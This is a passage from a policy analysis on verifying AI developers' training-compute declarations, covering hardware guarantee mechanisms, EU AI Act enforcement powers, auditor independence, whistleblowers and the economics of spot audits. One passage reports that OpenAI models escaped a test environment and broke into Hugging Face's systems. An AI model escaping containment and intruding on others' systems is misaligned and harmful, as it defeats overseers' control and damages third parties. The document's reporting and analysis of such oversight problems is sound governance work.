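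| FLOP receipts | Encrypting network cards; an early Nvidia system for protected computing on one server | A monitor that measures a chip's power | The shared FLOP log; sealed enclosures for AI chips |
| Re-running | Commercial devices that copy network traffic | Approximate checks of training segments; exact repetition of inference | The neutral cluster for large models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | General proof software | Proofs of inference and of single fine-tuning steps; fixed-order training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Proofs of full pre-training steps |

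Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept that developers could deploy within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chips with built-in guarantee processors would replace older chips in training the most advanced models 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work.

### Cost, old chips, backdoors and secrecy

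Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead far more readily than 20%. The designers of FLOP receipts aim for 1% to 2% in ordinary use and about 5% where regulations require the equipment. They roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. They think dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead. The equipment hasn't been built yet, so these figures show only that the overhead might be acceptable.

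Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, many without the necessary security features. Shavit argues that old chips will matter less as new ones become faster. This argument is weak if the threshold stays fixed, because 5,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in two months however fast their successors are. Retrofitting is a better answer. *Technical Options* suggests replacing a server's network card with one that also acts as the guarantee processor, and Cankaya would attach monitors to the network cables. Monitoring training this way is harder than monitoring inference, because either the monitored area must contain the whole training cluster or the devices must keep up with its fastest internal links.

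The most serious disagreement is about backdoors, hidden flaws that would let an insider falsify the count or spy on the developer. Petrie and colleagues would publish the guarantee processor's design and have experts take apart random samples to check that they match it. Three processors from different manufacturers could also compute each result, with the majority answer accepted. Cankaya considers these safeguards hopeless between rival states, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

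A regulator that audits companies in its own country faces a weaker opponent. A company would struggle to hide a major effort to break into its chips, and *Technical Options* suggests that even the limited security of existing hardware may be enough for domestic rules. This seems right for compute declarations, since a company that altered thousands of chips would also need many employees to keep quiet.

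Some versions of the guarantee processor could also block a chip from running work that breaks a rule, and Petrie and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this power. They propose requiring several states to approve each rule, or building devices that only verify, which is enough for a compute declaration.

Finally, developers worry that the monitoring equipment will leak their models. All the designs limit what leaves the building to fingerprints, signed totals or a pass-or-fail result. Cankaya points out that an auditor's device could still send out one bit of secret information each time it deliberately reported a fault. The two sides would therefore agree in advance on a maximum number of faults, which could not be zero because chips make mistakes of their own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and any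 one of them could make an honest developer fail a check.

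## Incentives, access and penalties

Proofs, receipts and inspections all cost money, so someone has to want an accurate figure enough to pay for them. In electricity supply, the bill provides that motive, because any meter error costs either the customer or the supplier money. Both can see the reading, so whoever is losing has evidence as well as a reason to complain, as the London shopkeeper of 1934 had. Customers who can't follow their bills are less likely to complain, as O2's double charges showed.

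Nobody buys the FLOP that a developer declares, so a compute declaration has no counterparty with money at stake. The developer runs the instruments, and the regulator's budget doesn't depend on the total. By contrast, the Indian and Tanzanian governments lost money when a telephone operator declared too little, so they had a reason to dispute the figure. If a developer understates its compute, the public bears the risk of a model that regulators don't supervise, but it never sees the declared figure.

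A few outsiders prefer a high figure. A cloud provider wants payment for every chip-hour, and a rival that already has the heavier duties would like its competitors to have them too. A company that modifies someone else's model also benefits, because the limit on its own compute is one third of the original total. If the original developer declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24, the limit falls from 3 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^24. But rivals and modifiers usually know only what the developer tells them.

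### Who gains from a false figure

A false declaration changes a developer's duties only if the declared and true totals fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The table shows the effect for five hypothetical developers that each declare half their real compute.

| True total | Declared total | Effect in the EU | Effect under the 10^26 laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^22 | Model may no longer count as general-purpose | None |
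| 1.6 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | No presumption of high-impact capabilities | None |
| 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | None | None |
| 1.6 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | None | Model falls below the threshold |
| 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | None | None |

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP, and the number has grown since. Most understatements would not bring such models under the threshold. Suppose 100 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Then 15 would drop below 10^25 if every developer reported half its true total, and about six would if every developer understated by 23%, the most the Commission's margin allows.

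The largest developers also have less to gain from exempting one more model, because they must already employ evaluators and report incidents for their other models. The temptation to understate compute is probably greatest for a smaller company whose first large model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. This suggests that some organisations value being below the threshold, though lobbying openly to raise it is not evidence that anyone would lie about a total.

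An undeclared model can be any size, and a developer might put it into a product without announcing it as a new model. A regulator that examined only declarations near the threshold would miss it.

### What the Commission can demand

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission request documents and information, evaluate models and require corrective measures. It can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

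The law firm Wilson Sonsini says in its WSGR Data Advisor that failing to answer a request accurately may itself lead to a fine. The AI Office can therefore deal, with little effort, with developers that sent no notification because they put their compute totals just below the threshold. If the Office asks for the total and the calculation behind it, a developer with a false figure must either correct it or give an answer that could lead to a fine.

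The Office, however, prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" to formal requests, and turns to its formal powers if the dialogues fail. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2025 also generally have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B, for which outsiders can make two good estimates, is one of these older models.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to specify the access it wants for an evaluation and a deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and may include the source code, the weights, the model's hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators looked at.

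The list does not name training logs or training clusters. A broad reading would include them, since the list gives only examples and a laboratory's employees can normally open its job logs. Article 92 also allows an evaluation to check a provider's compliance when documents alone are insufficient, and providers must state their training compute. In a mixed cluster, the chips that host the model may also have trained it.

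The wording better supports a narrow reading, because every item on the list is a way of gaining access to a model, and the regulation requires providers to give access to the necessary "elements of the general-purpose AI model". A log of finished jobs is a record about the model rather than an element of it. If a company trained its model in Texas and serves it from Ireland, only the Irish machines host it.

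The dispute may not matter much for the logs, because Article 91 lets the Commission request any further information it needs to assess compliance. The provider would then have to supply the logs, but it would make the copy itself, and an auditor could not tell from the copy alone whether any jobs were missing. Access to the training cluster is more doubtful. Without it, the auditor may be unable to repeat a few training steps on the original machines, which is the best test of a claimed utilisation.

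With access to the model, the Commission could check part of the calculation. It could count the parameters, P, from the weights and might find the number format in the source code. It could not determine from either how many tokens, D, the developer processed, so a provider could declare the correct P and a false D. Articles 91 and 92 are also directed at the model's provider and do not give the Commission an equivalent right to demand a cloud company's bills.

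The European Commission has five years to fine a provider for declaring a false total, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. A failure to notify probably continues for as long as the provider stays silent. It is less clear whether a false statement in a document continues, because the provider could argue that it acted only on the day it submitted the document. An auditor who suspects that an old figure is false should therefore send a formal request early, even before knowing what the logs contain.

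In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage. A dispute over a FLOP total would rarely meet those conditions.

### The first requests and the people behind them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the requests less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their heavier duties.

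Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Office asked how laboratories protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients or mention training compute. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

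The Commission later asked about safety incidents, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If the Act largely exempts tests before release, the Commission may also struggle to ask about the compute of a model that a developer says it has not released.

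*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. A company would not announce a training run it was hiding from regulators, so the EU could not learn of one this way.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have a technical background. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit at 36 people in late July. Three days later, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, though not all of them will work on advanced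 models. These staff evaluate models, follow up incidents and negotiate with providers, so only a few could spend their time tracing training logs.

The budget was small too. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million with which Britain had started its AI Safety Institute. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the standard of enforcement. Uuk also reports that three civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, saying that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute use.

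### Who appoints and pays the auditor

If the Office lacks the staff, it can use outside experts. Their independence depends partly on who chooses and pays them.

| Regime | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| American meter disputes, 1916 | State commission | Customer, through a test fee |
| British household meter samples | Supplier, from test stations that OPSS has approved | Supplier |
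| British telephone billing | Telephone company, from accredited approval bodies | Telephone company |
| Ghana's Common Platform | Government | Government, at a fixed monthly fee |
| India's audits of telecom revenue | The state's own auditor | State |
| EU model evaluations | European Commission | Commission, when it hires experts through public procurement |

An approval body loses its fee if a telephone company stops being its client, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Ofcom's veto over changes of auditor limits this risk. The European arrangement is more independent because the provider under examination neither selects nor pays the expert.

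The European Commission can choose experts from a standing list, from its scientific panel or through procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Neither factor automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban could leave too few candidates, because many people who can read a large cluster's logs learned to do so at an AI company. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence comes into serious doubt.

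European law does not require regular audits of compute totals. Independent experts can examine AI developers, but may never do so. British telephone companies, by contrast, pay auditors to check them regularly.

Having the government appoint the auditor also carries risks. Ghana's contractor received the same fee whatever it found, and its client was a ministry that wanted to announce large savings. The regulator might do better to charge developers a fee but assign the auditor itself. Britain's fee of 15 pence per certified meter was a partial precedent. A fee for each large model would cover some of the cost without letting a developer threaten to hire a different auditor.

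### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

Developers will resist handing over job logs if their secrets could reach competitors. Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements, and the expert must promise to keep the material confidential. A company can mark business secrets and supply a redacted version. If it does not do this when asked, the Commission may treat the material as public.

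The rules give more access to a company that the Commission accuses of a breach. Once the company has received the preliminary findings, a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the whole file, but they may not pass anything on to their client. If a cloud provider volunteered its billing records to show that a customer had understated its compute, the customer's outside advisers could probably read them, because anyone who volunteers documents agrees to this kind of access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, but some cloud providers may still prefer to say nothing about a valuable customer.

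Employees are another source of evidence, and perhaps the best one for undeclared runs. A large run involves engineers who start the jobs, technicians who replace broken chips and accountants who pay the electricity bill. Any of them could tell the regulator which cluster and which month to examine, so that it would not have to search the whole company's logs.

According to 高, the AI Office has opened three channels for such information. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, companies that build on a model can report its provider, and people who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to ABC News, so it could ask an engineer whether an unlabelled job had trained the model.

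Reporting channels have limits. Many engineers at the leading developers work in the United States, where an EU promise of confidentiality may not protect their jobs. Employees may also not know when something is wrong. Someone who starts a sampling job can see how many chips it uses, but not whether the finance team later leaves it out of the declared total. A disgruntled employee can also be mistaken or dishonest, so a tip should lead to an examination of the records.

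### Routine audits or spot checks

The AI Office could fully audit every declaration or only some of them. Suppose a full audit of the records takes four people ten weeks, and simply recalculating the total takes one person a week. For 100 models a year, full audits would need about 90 full-time auditors, more than twice the staff of the safety unit. Recalculating every total and fully auditing ten models would need about 11 auditors.

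At $5,000 per person-week, a full audit would cost the developer $200,000, about 3% of the $7 million that Erben and colleagues give as the rough cost of 10^25 FLOP. Finding qualified people is a bigger obstacle to auditing every model than the cost.

The main argument for routine audits is that they would catch honest mistakes. A developer that miscounts FLOP because of a software error has no reason to look for the error, and the regulator has no reason to suspect it. Regular audits would also make developers keep their logs in order and show auditors what normal utilisation looks like. Since every company would be treated the same, none could complain that officials had singled it out. This matters because European fines on American technology companies have already irritated President Trump.

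But routine audits can become a formality, especially when the company knows in advance which records the auditor will examine. Spot checks are less predictable and leave time to trace a suspicious job from the scheduler log to the finished model. Whether they also deter fraud depends on the fine. A developer that cares only about money will declare honestly if

q · d · F > G

where q is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that the audit finds the falsehood, F is the fine and G is what the developer saves by lying. Suppose lying saves €3 million and an audit has an 80% chance of exposing it. With a 10% chance of an audit, a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces an expected fine of up to €24 million, which should deter it. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the expected fine is at most €1.2 million, so lying pays. The regulator would have to audit more than a quarter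 of such companies, even if it always imposed the maximum.

Spot checks are thus weakest against smaller companies just above the threshold, which have the most to gain. One remedy is for the regulator to pick a tenth of the models each year and keep each model in the draw for five years. The chance of at least one audit is then 41%, which raises the small company's expected fine to €4.9 million. This works only if the developer still has its job logs in the fifth year.

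Another remedy is to audit some groups more often. The Office could recalculate every total, fully audit every model whose compute estimates come within a factor of two of a threshold, and audit a random sample of other models. It would have to draw this sample from all models on the market, because a developer that wrongly puts its model below the threshold won't be on the list of notifications.

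The regulator has to carry out audits at the rate it announces. Tanzania's tax authority completed only two of a possible 24 audits, so an operator that knew this would have put its chance of being audited in any one year at about 8%.
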